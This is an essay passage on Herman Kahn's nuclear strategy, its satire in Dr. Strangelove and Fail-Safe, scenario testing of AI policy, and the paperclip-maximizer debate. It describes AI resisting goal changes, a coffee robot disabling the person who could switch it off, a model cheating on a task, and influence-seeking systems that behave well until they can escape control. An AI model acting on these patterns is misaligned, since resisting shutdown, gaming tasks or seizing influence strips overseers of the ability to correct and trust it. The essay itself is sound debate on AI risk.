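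He had been more conciliatory in *On Thermonuclear War*, his 1961 letter answering William Lee Miller. He agreed that people should not overcome their basic moral revulsion at weapons of mass destruction, and that a technical approach "is not enough" at the moral level. He wanted both more dispassionate research and more humane concern, and doubted that either could help much without the other. But he argued that some people could suspend their awe, at some times and for some purposes, so that everyone else would know what they were talking about. Without that knowledge, he thought, moral judgements would rest on ignorance or error.

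Kahn said he had left out moral discussion because he was writing for professional students of strategy, and he thought that dwelling on revulsion would make his warnings about the arms race less persuasive to them. Leaving the moral questions to others is reasonable in a staff paper. It is harder to accept in a book that so many ordinary readers bought, and Kahn himself wrote in 1962 that moral factors must never be missing from public discussion. His critics supplied much of what he had left out, but some of it could not be added afterwards because, as Philip Green later argued, an analyst makes moral choices when he decides which losses to call tolerable.

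### "A warm, human error"

When critics complained about the icy rationality of RAND and the Hudson Institute, Kahn was tempted to ask, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He added that critics seldom attacked the analysts' methods, and then usually halfheartedly. This criticism was unfair to Rudolf Peierls, who had examined Kahn's assumptions the year before.

Kahn's question leaves out cold errors, and strategists made several. Kahn had discussed how the Soviet Union might use blackmail if it got well ahead in long-range missiles, the "missile gap" that worried American politicians. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had very few such missiles and that the United States was ahead. Boing Boing's *The Profits of Fear* charges that fascination with his subject and his status as a doomsayer tempted Kahn to cut corners on his science. It cites an influential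 paper warning that a surprise attack on American air bases could force the country to surrender. Other RAND analysts shared that fear, so the example is weak evidence about Kahn in particular.

Another error concerned Kahn's escalation ladder. In the post *Herman Kahn* (2009), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, wrote that Cold War writers on escalation had made a "badly mistaken" assumption that Soviet commanders would respect the rungs. He did not set out his evidence there, but Warsaw Pact plans released since the Cold War do include heavy nuclear strikes early in a European war.

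In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1962, Kahn answered this sort of criticism by saying that analysts might be misled by inadequate work, but "we are likely to be misled more grossly if we do not try". Krepon could identify the false assumption because Kahn had written his ladder down. A president who merely felt that a limited war would stay limited would have made the same assumption without giving anyone a chance to correct it.

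Kahn also rejected the view that calculation is useless when leaders may behave irrationally. He wrote that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safety system for an asylum, allowing for the inmates' behaviour. But unlike the engineer, who does not live in the asylum, strategists and the officials they advise would be inside the crisis they had planned for, with little sleep and bad information.

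### Whether the public debate improved

Kahn reported several arguments for keeping the discussion private, including that public discussion might inform the Soviets or weaken American resolve. One objector imagined a parent in a burning house who could save only one of two children, and thought it would be especially bad to agonise over the choice beforehand in front of the children. Kahn replied that a country's choices in a crisis depend on its earlier preparations. He thought the objections were wrong, but said he did not know for sure.

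He had two main reasons. When experts disagree in a democracy, laymen have to settle the matter, and they will settle it better if they know more. People outside the government may also have ideas that officials have missed. He conceded that some technical facts had to stay secret, but thought unclassified sources often approximated them well enough. He warned that if people called every attempt at detachment callous, specialists would retreat into private discussions, and the public would become more naive and more easily outraged.

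The record supports Kahn best on criticism from outsiders. Peierls, Green and Anatol Rapoport could criticise the strategists' reasoning in detail because Kahn had published it. No outsider could do this for the actual American war plan of 1961, because it was secret. Under that plan, the United States would have attacked China along with the Soviet Union even if China had stayed out of the war.

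The effect on the wider public is less clear. *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (Wang, 2014) quotes a passage that traces the nonchalant, would-be scientific way many people talk about nuclear war to the vocabulary Kahn set out to create. If that is right, he made it easier for people to discuss the subject, but also to treat it lightly. Kahn thought the public had learned during the 1950s to distinguish a war that killed two million people from one that killed a hundred million, which would mean that it began learning without his book.

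Interest in the subject also came and went. New America's *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023) opens with Kahn's request for "an unpleasant feat of imagination" and says that most people, including policymakers, had been focused on other matters while the nuclear situation changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought American attention back. Most likely, Kahn improved the argument among people who were already prepared to have it, but wars and crises did more than any book to determine how many people were prepared.

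### Testing AI policies against a written story

Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, complained that many people talked about superintelligence but few said, step by step, what they expected to happen. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he found it "kind of crazy" that nobody else had written a scenario they believed to be realistic. The team compared their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan. They said that describing a whole sequence of events made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right.

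Daniel Kokotajlo had tried this alone in August 2021 with a post about the years up to 2026. He had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond, but when he and his colleagues published the longer story, he said he had "chickened out". The team credits the earlier post with predicting American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason through intermediate steps, all more than a year before ChatGPT, but concedes that it got many things wrong. Kokotajlo's predictions were specific enough for an outsider to score, though a fair score would require checking every one.

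*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 blog post by the AI Futures Project, extended the idea from forecasts to advice. It proposed that anyone who recommends a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every company and government is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A writer who cannot produce such a story has found a serious problem with the policy.

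Several of the team's examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Someone who tries to describe "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may discover that they have no plan for it, however good the phrase sounds. A government that promises to retrain displaced workers has to say which jobs they will move to and how long it will be before AI does those too. The team also borrowed a question from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who asked what a country that beat China to AGI would do with its year in the lead. It might sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of economic growth until China caught up, and the slogan about winning the race doesn't specify which.

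The most convincing example is a mistake the team found in its own work while writing a scenario about what governments should do. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could write code better than the best humans. A robust agreement would need ways to check that neither side was cheating, and much of that technology did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed its views on what governments should do first. This is one case, reported by people who favour the method, and an arms control specialist would probably have raised the problem without a scenario. Kahn had devoted pages of his 1960 book to cheating, observing that a violator has the whole lifetime of an agreement to work out how to evade it.

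How useful a policy looks depends on the story chosen, as the example of legal liability shows. The team thought a law making AI developers pay for harm would matter little in *AI 2027* by the time OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4. But someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI would write a story in which courts still function and the threat of damages makes companies careful. The team accepted this, but said the method at least helps people see which future they disagree about.

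The team also listed drawbacks. Readers of a story cannot tell which parts the writer is confident about, and may argue over trivial details. A busy official can read a list of principles faster than a story. The writer may also become too attached to the one version of the future they have described in detail. The team therefore recommended policies that would work in many plausible worlds. It compared its test to requiring a blueprint from a builder who bids for a contract. A client would not hire a builder just for having a blueprint, but could reasonably reject one who had none.

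Governments and research groups have also tried writing sets of shorter scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each future and see what changes. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Having several scenarios makes it harder to become attached to one story, but short sketches are less likely than a detailed account to expose a gap in the order of events, such as a treaty signed before anyone can verify it.

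### Who has the power to decide

One reader objected under the post on the AI Futures Project's blog that governments don't always follow their interests, because leaders act on ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The team replied that it did not claim the world was in equilibrium. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its own interests, but the writer can still argue that the actor probably will.

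The other reader argued that scenarios "instantiate authority". Anyone who writes one has to decide, perhaps without noticing, who may act, who can overrule whom and which actors will comply without being forced. If nobody has the legitimate power to order a pause during a race, a story in which a pause happens does not test the policy. The reader wanted writers to set out who can act, when, and what the downsides would be.

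*AI 2027* is open to this criticism because its plot requires everyone to obey the committee that votes on Agent-4. A real chief executive might ignore the vote or sue, and a president might overrule it. The team answered other comments under the post, but no reply to this one appears there. The team's method partly addresses the problem, because a writer who checks whether each actor would follow its interests should also ask why the losing side in a vote would comply. The team's tabletop exercises also help, since each player pursues the aims of an assigned role and can refuse to cooperate.

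That does not fully answer the objection. A player can pursue a president's interests skilfully without knowing whether the law lets a president shut down a company's computers, or how long a court would take to decide. To close that gap, a writer whose scenario has the government order a shutdown would need to name the law it relies on, say who would carry out the order, and describe what happens if the company refuses.

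## Dr. Strangelove and Fail-Safe as answers to the strategists

The AI Futures Project would test a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. In the early 1960s the American film director Stanley Kubrick did much the same with nuclear deterrence. He planned a serious thriller about a war that starts by mistake, and he tried to imagine each scene as it would really happen. He kept throwing out ideas because people would laugh at them. *Two of the MADdest Scientists* (Stillman, 2008) quotes an interview in which Kubrick said that after a month or so he realised these ideas were his most truthful.

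Stanley Kubrick turned the thriller *Red Alert* into *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, which Columbia Pictures released in January 1964. This kind of satire has characters act on the planners' assumptions and leaves the audience to find the result absurd. Herman Kahn had attacked the Homicide Pact Machine in the same way. The method has a weakness, because the satirist also picks the characters and can make them all fools.

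### From thriller to comedy

Kubrick started from *Red Alert* (1958), a novel by Royal Air Force officer Peter George. Kubrick's company paid about $3,000 for the screen rights. In the novel, a dying American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, using a plan that lets a lower commander retaliate if an enemy strike has killed the government's leaders. The president helps the Soviets hunt the bombers and offers them Atlantic City in compensation if the last one destroys its target. The bomber fails to do so, and the world survives.

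Kubrick read the strategists closely. According to a February 1964 *Newsweek* article reproduced by Archivio Kubrick, he had read some 70 books on nuclear war in six years and subscribed to *Missiles and Rockets*. In November 1961 he wrote to his film editor recommending Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* and a book by Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. He also consulted Kahn and Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on deterrence.

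The comedy in *Dr. Strangelove* came from the plot. Kubrick could not see how a president would ask the Soviet premier to shoot down American planes without sounding ridiculous, so in the film the two leaders argue on the telephone about which of them is sorrier. In late 1962 he hired the comic novelist Terry Southern to sharpen the script.

In the finished film, General Jack D. Ripper sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union because he thinks Communists are polluting Americans' bodily fluids by fluoridating the water. President Merkin Muffley gathers his advisers in the War Room, among them General Buck Turgidson and Dr. Strangelove, a former Nazi who uses a wheelchair. They recall every bomber except one, and the bomb it drops sets off a Soviet device that will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years.

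### Kahn's book in the War Room

The Soviet device in Dr. Strangelove is Kahn's Doomsday Machine with two changes. Kahn's imaginary computer would set off the machine after about five nuclear explosions, but in the film one bomb is enough. The film's Soviet leaders have also kept their machine secret, because the premier planned to announce it at a Party Congress. Strangelove is appalled, because a secret machine cannot deter an attack.

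Strangelove adds that he once commissioned a study of such a machine from the "Bland Corporation" and concluded that it was not a practical deterrent. Kahn held the same opinion. The Dissenter's *Sixty Years Of 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2024) notes that the company's name is a joke about RAND.

Turgidson borrows Kahn's language. He urges the president to follow Ripper's attack with a full-scale one, presenting the choice as between two "regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable, postwar environments", one with twenty million dead and the other with 150 million. Kahn had titled a table "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". Muffley objects that this is mass murder, the phrase James Newman had used about Kahn's book. Turgidson admits that Americans would get their hair mussed, but promises "no more than ten to twenty million killed, tops", depending on the breaks. *Newsweek* misquoted Turgidson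 as saying "megadeaths", the unit printed on his binder.

Kahn used his table to help argue for shelters and other preparations, whereas Turgidson uses his numbers to recommend starting a war at once. Critics could say that Kahn's argument leads easily to Turgidson's, given Kahn's interest in a first-strike capability. But Kahn also said that no policymaker could comfortably go to war based on his speculations.

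At the end of the film, Strangelove proposes to save several hundred thousand people in deep mine shafts. A computer would choose them for youth, health, fertility, intelligence and useful skills, and top politicians and generals would have reserved places (dialogue reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, 2002). With ten women to each man, he guesses, they could regain the present gross national product within twenty years. Kahn had suggested that New Yorkers might shelter in caverns and that industry could build factories underground. Kahn's table also gave a recovery time of twenty years, but for a war that killed forty million people, while Strangelove's estimate is for a country that has lost nearly everybody.

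Muffley then asks whether the survivors would be so grief-stricken that they would envy the dead. Kahn had titled a chapter "Will the Survivors Envy the Dead?" and had answered that, with adequate preparations, most of them and their descendants could live normal and happy lives. Strangelove predicts that the survivors will feel nostalgia for those left behind and bold curiosity about the adventure ahead. Turgidson worries that the Soviets will dig more shelters and open a "mineshaft gap". The line is a joke about the missile gap, which the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in early 1961 that he could not find.

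According to Stillman, Kubrick told the critic Alexander Walker that it would be "difficult, and dramatically redundant" to try to outdo the inhumanity of the strategists' statistics and language. But he did outdo Kahn in the mine-shaft scene, where Strangelove plans to preserve the nation by breeding, which Kahn had never proposed.

### Kahn's jokes and Kubrick's

Kahn was already making audiences laugh about nuclear war. His briefings for officers and analysts could last three days. He would sweat, totter and wander in front of the projector, so that the charts appeared on his enormous stomach. He told officers of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, that they had "wargasms" instead of war plans. *Dr. Strangelove* is also full of sexual jokes, and Kubrick confirmed to a Cornell art historian that they were intentional.

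In one briefing, which the Washington Examiner quotes, Kahn took up the real difficulty that the United States had to seem willing to punish the Soviet Union severely, yet the Soviets had to know that the punishment would be limited. His solution was to put a general like Curtis LeMay, who really would hit hard, in command of the bombers and make the job hereditary. The job of LeMay's assistant, also hereditary, would be to shoot him when war broke out. The missiles in Europe, which made the Russians nervous, would go to Bertrand Russell, who would never fire them, and his assistant would shoot him in a crisis.

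Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, Kahn's biographer, thinks that Kubrick copied Kahn's comic manner as much as he mocked it. She argues that both men believed sick humour loosened public inhibitions, and she compares Kahn with stand-up comedians of the time such as Lenny Bruce. Kubrick clearly borrowed Kahn's phrases, but it is harder to show that he borrowed the manner, because the film's comedy had other sources. Its co-writer Terry Southern was a friend of Bruce, and Peter Sellers, who played both Muffley and Strangelove, improvised much of his dialogue. Kahn and Kubrick also joked for different ends. Kahn hoped that a relaxed audience would go on to consider his remedies. Kubrick told the *New York Times* that his theme was that "there is no technical solution" to the problem of the bomb, and that even perfectly inspected disarmament would fail without a moral change in nations and people.

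Kahn liked Dr. Strangelove. According to the Washington Examiner's review of Ghamari-Tabrizi's book, he was teasing when he asked Kubrick after a special screening whether he wasn't entitled to a royalty. Kubrick missed the joke and answered sternly, "It doesn't work that way." People often repeat the story as though Kahn had made a serious claim. He joked about most things, so the Examiner's version is plausible, but only someone in the room could be sure of his tone.

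### The professor in *Fail-Safe*

*Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, also has a strategist, Professor Groeteschele. Sidney Lumet, who directed the 1964 film version, said in his commentary that Kahn was the model. Early in the film Groeteschele, played by Walter Matthau, tells party guests that a war that killed sixty million people would be better than one that killed a hundred million. This is Kahn's central argument, and Matthau makes it chilling. Later Groeteschele urges the government to let a mistaken attack go ahead, arguing that the Soviets will surrender.

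In *Fail-Safe*, the attack begins when an electronic part fails and sends a group of bombers to Moscow. To convince the Soviet premier that it was an accident, the president promises to destroy New York, where his own wife is staying, and keeps his word. George and Kubrick thought the plot was too close to *Red Alert* and sued. Under the settlement, Columbia acquired the rival film and released it eight months after *Dr. Strangelove*, to good reviews and modest ticket sales.

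*Fail-Safe* had sold 280,000 copies when *Time* magazine attacked it. In their introduction, Burdick and Wheeler had called the novel a "true" story and said that the laws of probability guaranteed an accident like the one it described sooner or later. *Time* replied that they had the system backwards. A bomber that reached its waiting point had to turn round unless its pilot received a spoken order to go on, so a breakdown in communications would send the planes home. The magazine also denied that the Air Force had the machines or black boxes in the story.

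The appeal to probability is weaker than it sounds. If the chance of an accidental war is one per cent every year, the chance of one within a century is about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, the chance within a century is about one per cent. An accident becomes almost certain given enough time, but how much time depends on the yearly chance, which Burdick and Wheeler did not know and which better safeguards could reduce.

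Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, called the novel *Fail-Safe* "intellectually scandalous" in a review and expanded the review into a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. The drama critic Robert Brustein, reviewing *Dr. Strangelove* in The New York Review of Books, mocked Hook for using close technical reasoning against a second-rate fantasy. Hook's colleague Kenneth Stern then argued with Brustein in the magazine's letters pages over whether anyone should refute fiction as if it were fact. Stern thought a bestseller could spread a false belief about the country's defences whatever its artistic merits. Brustein answered that Hook could not tell imagination from reality.

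Hook (1964) had a stronger argument than Brustein on one point, because the novelists had claimed to be telling the truth. Brustein said nobody except Hook had taken the claim seriously, but he offered no evidence, and *Time* thought the claim had helped sell the book. Hook also objected that the novel slandered the government's scientific advisers as money-hungry monsters.

Hook's prediction about the novel's effects had less support. In a reply printed beneath a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues, Brustein quotes Hook as warning that hysteria might lead to cuts in American defence, which would embolden the Communists and make them more stubborn in disarmament talks. This was also a catastrophe scenario, and Hook gave no more reason to think it likely than the novelists had given for theirs.

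In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning systems report a Soviet missile attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked other sensors, found nothing and stood the crews down. Burdick and Wheeler were right that a small component could cause a dangerous alarm, but the safeguards that Hook trusted worked in this case.

### Automatic retaliation and the men in charge of it

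In *Dr. Strangelove*, the attack starts with a valid order, not a mechanical failure. Ripper gives it under a plan meant to ensure retaliation even if the president was killed. Lindley (2009), a teaching guide to the film, explains how such a plan addresses the doubt, which Kahn shared, that a sane president would carry out the threat. A government can make the threat more believable by giving up some control to a machine or to base commanders, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw his steering wheel out of the window. But giving up control also makes disaster more likely if there is a mistake or a madman. Lindley concedes that it may be unfair to condemn the machine for one slip, but one slip can be catastrophic when nobody can stop the machine.

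Kahn had made the same objection to his own imaginary machine, and he later used the image of the steering wheel. The film added the point about secrecy, which also applied to real nuclear plans. Ellsberg called it the "Strangelove Paradox" in his memoir of nuclear planning. American presidents had secretly given some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. By most accounts Perimeter still required officers in a bunker to act, and it was not built to kill everyone. But it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

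Kubrick's claim that there was no technical solution was too strong. In 1962 the United States began fitting some of its weapons with locks that a commander could open only with a code from higher up. The Strategic Air Command's bombers did not get them until years later. Such locks would have stopped Ripper, but they don't protect against a president who gives a bad order.

Bosley Crowther, the *New York Times* critic, objected that nearly everyone in *Dr. Strangelove* was stupid, insane or psychopathic, and asked what the film proved. The Quincy Institute's *On Missing Dr. Strangelove* answers that Kubrick set out to unsettle people rather than prove anything. That is a fair defence of a comedy, but the characters weaken the film as an argument against the strategists, because Kahn had worried more about sane leaders who might fire first out of fear than about mad ones.

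Lewis Mumford, a critic of modern technology, defended the film in a letter to the *New York Times*, quoted in Film Sufi's *Dr. Strangelove* (2011). He thought the sickness lay in a democracy that had adopted such a policy "without even the pretense of open public debate". Kahn also wanted laymen to join the debate and could have agreed with much of this.

The essayist Susan Sontag doubted that *Dr. Strangelove* was political at all. Liberals at the early screenings had expected mobs outside the cinemas, but there were no pickets and the film broke box-office records. In *Theater, Etc* (1964), she wrote that it made fun of safe targets such as Texas, chewing gum and the defence establishment, and that its cheerful ending offered "nihilism for the masses". Brustein saw much the same effect but praised it, saying that the film released feelings of impotence and frustration, according to TCM's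 *The Critics' Corner on Dr. Strangelove*. Neither had evidence of what audiences did afterwards. Researchers later surveyed viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, but there seems to have been no comparable study of *Dr. Strangelove*.

The effect of *Dr. Strangelove* on Kahn's reputation is easier to see. The Federation of American Scientists names Kahn, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and the physicist Edward Teller as sources for Strangelove, and Sellers said he had always had von Braun in mind. Yet The Spectator's *Tailpiece* (1965) reported that filmgoers and disarmers took both Strangelove and *Fail-Safe*'s Groeteschele for Kahn, and remarked that Kahn himself was fat and laughed easily. The same year The New York Review of Books said the public saw Kahn as a mad scientist from its nuclear nightmares.

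In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn argued against small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, even if they proved militarily useful, because he feared that they would blur the line between nuclear and ordinary war. People who knew him only from films would have expected him to welcome any use of nuclear weapons.

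## The paperclip maximizer and the charge that AI risk is a cartoon

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and that destroys everything else, including people, to make more of them. Like Kahn's Doomsday Machine, it is an extreme case invented to make a point, and many people know it without knowing the point. Critics who think AI risk is a cartoon often begin with it. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) declined a public debate with Alexander and repeated that most "doomer scenarios" were preposterous, starting with the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips.

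### From a conference paper to a computer game

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had only a few pages for *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and told readers to expect "a cartoonish sketch". He argued that a superintelligence need not have motives like ours. It might want only to serve humanity, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper he imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in the system's goals, so that it turned the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

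Bostrom thought a superintelligence could end disease and poverty and protect people from other dangers, such as weapons built with nanotechnology. He concluded that the safest course was probably to build one with great care as soon as possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a claim to an earlier version. The wiki on LessWrong, the online forum he founded, has credited different sources. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a copy of the entry, credits Bostrom's paper. The edit history in Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that an editor deleted a reference to conversations between the two men around 2003 and credited Yudkowsky's post on the Extropians' mailing list, a list for enthusiasts of future technology. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, so Bostrom was reading him at the time.

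The example reached a wider public through Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then buys machines and earns people's trust, partly by curing cancer and bringing about world peace. With enough trust, the player can release drones that hypnotise the population. The player then takes the Earth apart for wire and sends out probes that copy themselves across space, until all the matter in the universe has become paperclips.

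Hundreds of thousands of people played *Universal Paperclips* within a couple of weeks of its release. The game conveys one part of Bostrom's argument better than his paper does, because players with no malice toward humanity release the drones just to raise their paperclip count. But it cannot show that a real AI would behave the same way, since Lantz wrote the rules that reward releasing them.

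### What the paperclips stand for

In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) separated the two ideas behind the example. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some exceptions, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. High intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind or lead it to lose interest in paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reason to gain resources and keep running. This claim is also a step in the argument behind *AI 2027*.

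Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a simpler version in a 2019 exchange among researchers, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the exchange, quotes Russell's conclusion that the robot will necessarily press the button, with "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

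Suppose a robot left running delivers the coffee with probability *q*, the person switches it off first with probability *p*, and the reward is 1 for a delivered coffee and 0 otherwise. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is (1 − *p*) × *q*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is *q*. With a 90 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, the figures are 0.891 and 0.900. The gain is tiny, but a machine that only maximizes this reward has no reason to forgo it.

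A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot presses the button. Any penalty larger than *p* × *q*, here 0.009, makes leaving the person alone the better choice for the robot. But the penalty covers only that button, so if the robot can also lock the door or send the person on an errand, the designer has to think of those too. Russell's result is a theorem about a toy world in which the robot calculates perfectly and has one fixed goal, and much of the dispute is about whether real systems would be like that.

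Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, has proved that in many simplified environments, keeping one's options open is optimal for most possible goals. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he agreed with some points on each side of the 2019 exchange but thought the exchange might confuse a newcomer. He later objected to people citing his theorem as evidence about trained AI systems, which need not perfectly maximise anything.

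Bostrom's argument was also conditional on a system having a clear top goal. He reasoned that such a system would not willingly change the goal, because doing so would make it harder to achieve. He accepted that this might not apply to humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal. In 2003 he thought it would be wise to build a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, provided the goal was friendly, but the leading AI companies have not built their systems this way.

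### A factory accident and a new name

Many people took the example as a prediction that somebody would tell a factory's software to make paperclips and forget to tell it when to stop. Bostrom encouraged this reading with the version in *Superintelligence*, in which an AI's makers design it to manage a factory and give it the goal of maximising paperclip production. In The Economist's retelling, which Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips* reproduces, an AI "decides" to amass paperclips. The Economist called the scenario "apparently silly" but used it to make the serious point that AIs need not have human motives.

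The example is deliberately silly. According to the older wiki entry, it uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. An AI that wiped out humanity to eliminate cancer would illustrate the same argument, but readers might start arguing about medicine. Paperclips avoided that distraction but also made the argument easy to laugh at.

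By April 2023, LessWrong's wiki had renamed its "Paperclip maximizer" entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The entry describes an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes. According to the entry, Yudkowsky said readers had drawn the wrong lesson from the story. They thought the humans had given the AI a bad goal, which researchers call outer misalignment. He had meant inner misalignment, in which humans try to instil one goal but training produces a system that cares about something they never intended. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and sex rather than a wish for descendants, and many people now drink diet cola and use contraception.

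The explanation fits present AI better than the factory story, because developers cannot write a goal directly into a trained network, but it is harder to confirm as history. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes programmers making a mistake in designing the goal system, which sounds more like a bad goal than a failure of training. Yudkowsky could not have used the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment in his original post, because researchers introduced them only in 2019, although he may have had the idea.

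The new name did not catch on outside the forum. Pinker still wrote about paperclips in September 2026, and so did journalists sympathetic to the argument. "Squiggle" is closer to what Yudkowsky meant, but newcomers can't understand the word without the whole explanation.

### "Artificially stupid"

Pinker published the best-known version of the objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract that Popular Science ran as *We're told to fear robots*, he argued that the scenarios are self-refuting because they rely on two absurd assumptions. The first is that humans could be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the machine could be clever enough to rearrange matter, yet unable to see what people meant by a simple request. Pinker regarded the ability to interpret a speaker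 in context and balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence. He compared the paperclip machine to a robot in a television comedy that hears "Grab the waiter" and hoists the maître d' over its head. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his verdict that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid".

The other main objection concerns motivation. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which machines did not. Pinker similarly thought that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because humans happen to have both. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that people can accept a machine that knows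 a great deal but are frightened by one that wants something.

LeCun did not deny that a badly designed machine could be dangerous. When Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, asked for his response to Russell's argument, LeCun answered that the coffee robot would lose its reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Asked about Bostrom's paperclips in a later interview, reposted by AIPressRoom, he compared such a system to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

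Pinker similarly told anyone who imagined a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" not to build one. Kahn had drawn the same conclusion about his Doomsday Machine. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban anyone from building a superintelligence, so they disagree with Pinker mainly about whether companies might build a dangerous one without intending to.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

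Bostrom had already accepted part of Pinker's point in 2003. He expected that a superintelligence could help people work out the "real intention" of their requests, which would reduce the danger of careless wording. But he thought the danger lay in the goal the system starts with. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that an AI might understand that its programmers had meant something else, but would use that knowledge only to pursue the goal they had actually given it.

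People often understand what others want without trying to provide it. A tax adviser may understand what Parliament intended by a law better than most of its members do, and may use that understanding to help a client avoid the tax. Nobody would call the adviser stupid. To rule out the paperclip machine, Pinker must show that a system which understands what people want will also try to provide it, and his argument about the meaning of "intelligence" does not show this. His own article says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

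Progress since 2018 has helped both sides of this dispute. Chatbots now interpret ordinary requests well, so the idea of a machine that destroys the world through a misunderstanding looks dated. But companies have found models that understood a task and cheated on it anyway, such as the OpenAI model that wrote "let's hack" in its notes.

LeCun's objection holds up better against this reply because it concerns what engineers would choose to build. But his safeguards belong to a design he calls objective-driven AI, in which the machine can only pursue objectives that people have specified, within guardrails they have set. In the interview about paperclips, he said that nobody had yet demonstrated such a system. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reported in 2025 that he still expected these systems to be safe by construction, much as careful engineering makes airliners safe. If he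 is right, the reassurance applies to those future machines, not to the language models that companies sell now.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks both the fears and the replies take too much for granted. He argues that nearly all the scenarios assume an AI will be an agent with a single set of goals or drives, as people are. He thinks a language model only appears to deceive people, just as a chatbot only appears to love them, because it has no interests to serve. Apparent deception can still lose someone money, but Boudry's argument matters for the larger claim about AI risk, since a machine with no stable goal would be unlikely to carry out a plan that takes years. How stable the goals of trained systems are is an empirical question that the paperclip thought experiment can't settle.

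### Disasters without a maximizer

Some people who worry about AI also disliked the cartoon. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, began his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) by saying that catastrophe would probably not resemble the stereotype, in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everybody. In the first half, machine learning makes society much better at achieving goals it can measure. It is easier to train a system to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. As companies and governments come to depend on such systems, people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct what has gone wrong.

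In the second half of Christiano's essay, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, because gaining influence is a good way to score well on many tasks. These systems behave properly while that serves them. Then a war or natural disaster makes many automated systems fail at once, and people cannot get control back. Humans still lose power to machines, but without a single mastermind or a sudden leap in intelligence.

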